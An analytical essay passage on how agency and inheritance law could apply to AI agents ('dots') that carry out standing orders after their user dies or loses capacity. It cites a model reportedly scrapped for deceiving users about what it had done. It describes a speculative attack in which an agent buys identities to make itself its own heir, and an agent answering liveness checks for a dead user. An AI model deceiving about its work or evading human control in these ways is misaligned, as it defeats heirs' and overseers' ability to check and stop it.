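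| Order | Acts before word of the death arrives | After word arrives | Who may change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | The payment should stand | Stop, except to protect the property | Ruth |
| Shares | The sale should stand | Cancel the order | Ruth |
| Donation | The gift should stand if Pardee clearly authorised it | Stop | Ruth can end it, but needs the will or the beneficiaries' consent to continue it |
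| Message | Nothing to undo | Hold the message | Ruth, after asking Walt |
| Deletion | None, because the order starts at death | Lock the folder and tell Ruth | Ruth, subject to the will and any court order |

The rent is the best case for letting the dot continue. A lease doesn't normally end when the tenant dies, so the estate would probably owe the money anyway, and an unpaid storage company can eventually sell the unit's contents. Nobody has authority to pay on April 1, but Ruth could ratify the payment a day later. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted, a bank may keep paying a dead customer's cheques for ten days after the death, even if it knows about the death, unless someone with a claim to the account tells it to stop. AI agents could have a similar grace period for small payments that protect property, but it would have to be longer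 than ten days to cover the time before a court appoints an executor.

The share order is harder on the heirs. If the dot sold the shares on March 2, the sale binds the estate even though the money arrives after the death. That is close to *Capuzzi*, where the son had already done everything required of him. But suppose the dot learns of the death on March 5, the price reaches $50 on March 10, and it has fallen to $35 by the time Ruth can sell. Stopping costs the estate $6,000. The dot should still have stopped, because the shares now belong to other people, who might have wanted to keep them, and Pardee chose her price for her own reasons. A will or a trust could have given someone the power to sell.

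Even a human agent for a living principal needs express permission to make gifts like the library donation. After March 3, each $100 comes out of money that belongs to Pardee's heirs and creditors. As executor, Ruth can't give away the estate even if she is certain that her aunt would have wanted to keep supporting the library. Pardee knew how to make a lasting gift, since she left $200,000 for the bookkeeping class.

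The birthday message costs no money to send, and agency law offers little guidance on it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives "Mom's Birthday" as an example of a recurring task. It has no end date, so a user can easily create an order that continues after somebody has died. Whether to send this message depends on whether Pardee meant it to go out after her death. If she wrote Walt a letter to open on his fortieth birthday, sending it is like posting an envelope she left in a drawer. If she set up a yearly greeting because she kept forgetting the date, Walt would receive a message from his dead mother that she never intended. The dot should hold it and let Ruth ask Walt. Writing new greetings in her voice would be imitating her, which needs her consent as well as his.

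Pardee's deletion order is among the legally weakest of the five, though it looks the most legitimate because she wrote it specifically for after her death. She was trying to control property after death without the signature and witnesses a will requires, and the authority of whoever should carry out the order ends when she dies. A company's online tool can sometimes override a will, but the statute that allows this covers instructions about disclosing an account's contents under a separate agreement, and a line in a dot's task list probably doesn't count. Deletion also can't be undone, and the folder might hold love letters or the only copy of a deed. A dot that locked the folder without opening it and told Ruth about the order would protect Pardee's privacy for the moment and leave the decision with someone a court can hold responsible. Pardee's privacy would then depend on Ruth's discretion,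 as it does for the paper letters.

Pardee could have avoided some of this with one of the Custom Rules that OpenAI lets users set for their dots, such as "If you learn that I have died, pause everything and email Ruth." An order like this raises much less difficulty than the other five because stopping payments, unlike making them, requires hardly any authority.

### Silence is weak evidence of death

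An AI agent may hear nothing from its principal for a month because she has died, or because she is on a cruise. Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 5,000 die in a year and another 30,000 go silent for a month because they are travelling, ill or bored with the product. A rule that cancelled all of a user's instructions after a month's silence would affect six living users for each dead one. These figures are invented, but any rule that reacts quickly will affect more living users than dead ones, because far more people take a break from an app than die.

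How the AI agent should respond to such a signal depends on which mistake is worse. If it pays a dead woman's storage rent, her estate loses at most $150, which it probably owed. If it stops paying for a woman in hospital, she may lose everything in the unit. With deletion, acting is the worse mistake, because waiting does a dead user very little harm and mistakenly deleting a living user's letters can't be undone. So a month's silence is a good reason to suspend the deletion and the share sale and to try to reach Pardee, then a person she has named, but it isn't a good reason to stop paying the rent.

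An AI agent that reads a user's email will often get stronger evidence. Carl could be ignorant of his sister's death for days, but a dot connected to her inbox might receive a condolence message within the hour. It would be odd to call the dot ignorant when the news was among the messages it was processing, or to call a provider ignorant when its support staff had received a death certificate but hadn't passed it on. But a single email could be a hoax, so the dot should pause and ask for confirmation, and nobody should gain control of the account until they produce a death certificate and proof of their authority.

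### A user who can no longer decide

If Pardee has a stroke instead, her bills keep coming. A dot should keep paying the routine ones, for the same reason that legislatures made powers of attorney durable. Stopping everything would leave her without help when she couldn't manage her own affairs.

If Carl holds a durable power of attorney, he should be able to direct the dot, and he would be responsible for what he did with it, just as he would be if he used Pardee's online banking. Pardee's settings don't give the dot a similar power of its own. If nobody holds a durable power, the dot could keep paying existing bills of the usual size and alert whomever Pardee named, while the family applied for a guardian. It shouldn't sign her up for a nursing home or sell her investments to pay for it, even if that looked sensible.

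Incapacity is also harder to establish than death. No certificate marks the early stages of dementia, and Pardee may be able to choose a television but not to judge a stranger's investment scheme. A dot might notice that she has ordered the same coat four times, but that doesn't qualify it to decide that she has lost capacity, and a mistake would take away an adult's control of her own money. A dot could instead use a milder version of a springing power. While she is well, Pardee would agree that any unusual payment over $5,000 will wait two days while Carl hears about it.

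### Who may rewrite the order

Suppose Pardee's will had arranged for an AI agent to continue the $100 a month, and the library closes two years after her death. The agent has ten years of her emails and finds from them that she cared about teaching adults to read. It could switch the money to a literacy charity within a second, and it might well be right to do so.

The law usually gives this decision to someone other than the trustee, such as a trust protector or a court applying cy-près. The bank that runs Pardee's evening class can propose teaching welding, but it can't make that change on its own. The main lesson for AI agents is that software carrying out a dead person's instructions shouldn't also decide what those instructions ought to have been.

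One reason is that whoever carries out the instructions may gain from changing them. If Meta takes a cut of each transaction, it earns more from an AI agent that finds new things to do with a dead user's money than from one that stops. Another is that a judge hears from people who disagree. Walt might tell the judge that his mother had quarrelled with the literacy charity in a conversation that no email mentions. A third is that a provider may use the same model for millions of people. A trustee who misjudges a settlor harms one family, but one bad assumption in the model about what the dead would want could affect a great many estates at once.

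The law does let some people who carry out instructions change them. Some trustees can decant, for example, and charities can revise old restrictions on small funds. But a settlor or a statute gave them these powers, and a court can review what they did.

It also applies to purposes, not to every detail. If the library changes banks, the payments have to go to the new account, and that doesn't require a judge. But messages announcing new bank details are a common fraud, and a principal who has died can't call the library to check. Distinguishing a detail from a purpose is no easier for software than it was for the judges in the Barnes case.

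The harder objection is the cost of going to court. Trusts are usually worth the lawyers' fees, but nobody will litigate over $100 a month. If the only choices are going to court or doing nothing, the money will sit unspent, as Thomas Betton's would have. An AI agent that asked permission for everything would be little better. Ruth might read the first ten requests carefully and approve the next ninety without reading them, so her approval would protect nobody.

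A named person with narrow powers is a reasonable compromise. Pardee could let Ruth choose a replacement charity by answering one message, in which the AI agent suggests three and shows the emails behind each suggestion. Ruth would be responsible for the choice. Routine payments within limits that Pardee set would need no approval. This works less well after Ruth dies. For an order this small, an end date is then better than a successor who never met Pardee.

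### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties. Software can't, so the threat of a lawsuit has to fall on a company. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that when a system cultivates a user's trust, the business that deployed it should owe the user duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and shouldn't be able to disclaim them in its standard terms. Marks would have courts consider marketing such as OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, which has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you". OpenAI's terms currently limit its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, as far as local law permits. If Pardee paid $20 a month, her estate could recover at most $240 under that cap.

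The good-faith rules are riskier when an agent can act quickly. Carl might sell a car before hearing of the death, but an AI agent with a brokerage account could make thousands of trades. Heirs can reasonably bear the risk of one mistaken sale, but protection for an AI agent should come with a limit on how much it can spend or sell without hearing from the user.

Pardee might also have several AI agents from different companies, each of which can pass work to others. Telling one that she has died doesn't inform the rest. Ruth may not know how many there are, and one that nobody has told could go on sending emails for months. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon get their own email addresses, so the library might be corresponding with one without knowing that the donor is dead. The disclosure that Riedl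 and Desai call for should include the user's death. Once an AI agent has reliable word of a death, it should stop writing to people as if its user were alive.

Some of the differences make software easier to control. Carl can ignore a letter revoking his authority and keep using the chequebook, but a dot runs on its provider's computers and reaches Pardee's money through her bank, so either company can cut it off. Desai and Riedl make this point about APIs. For Ruth, notifying the bank may therefore be more effective than reasoning with the dot. A provider could also overnight give every AI agent it runs the same rule about what to do when a principal dies, which no legislature can do with human agents.

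The provider's control is also a weakness. OpenAI could replace the model behind Pardee's dot while she was in hospital, and the new model might read her orders differently. A human agent doesn't normally have an employer who can change his judgment this way. Ruth shouldn't rely on an AI agent's own account of its work either. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* notes that OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched on a different model, but an executor should still compare the dot's history with the bank statements.

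### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

Some AI agents have no provider that can switch them off. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider AI agents that run on a blockchain, hold their own money and pay for their own computing. The Spore.fun project has run such AI agents since 2024. If the owner dies or loses the access keys, the blockchain does not record it. The AI agent keeps trading until it runs out of money, and anyone who sends it more can revive it. Hu and Fangting call these ownerless AI agents "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

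Their protocol is speculative design, written as an invented technical standard dated February 2035. It requires every AI agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool, much as land without an heir once went back to the lord.

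Hu and Fangting then attacked their own design, using language models to help play both sides. Criminals could take over a living owner's AI agents by bribing the people who certify deaths, or hide a real death and keep collecting the profits. Worst of all, the automatic transfer creates a motive to kill the owner, as in the Afterlife Delegation Protocol. Ordinary inheritance creates that motive too, but courts generally refuse to let killers inherit, and an automatic transfer would go through before a murder trial.

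The revised protocol requires several independent witnesses to a death, delays the transfer, and lets the supposedly dead person cancel it by proving they are alive. Each safeguard brings back something like a registrar, a notary or a court, which people had used a blockchain to avoid.

In the last attack, the AI agent arranges to inherit itself. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and registers the resulting fictional human as its heir. When the real owner dies, the paperwork is in order but no human controls the agent. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between attackers and defenders has no end, because every defence is a stricter test of who is human and a capable enough AI agent may pass it. They invented the moves on both sides, so the exercise doesn't show how likely any of this is.

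Something similar could happen to Pardee without any scheme. Suppose her provider emails her every six months to ask whether she still wants her dot to continue, and the dot has permission to handle routine messages in her inbox. The dot could answer yes on her behalf for years after her death. A check on whether the user is alive has to go through a channel that the AI agent can't use, such as a phone call to Pardee or a letter to Ruth.
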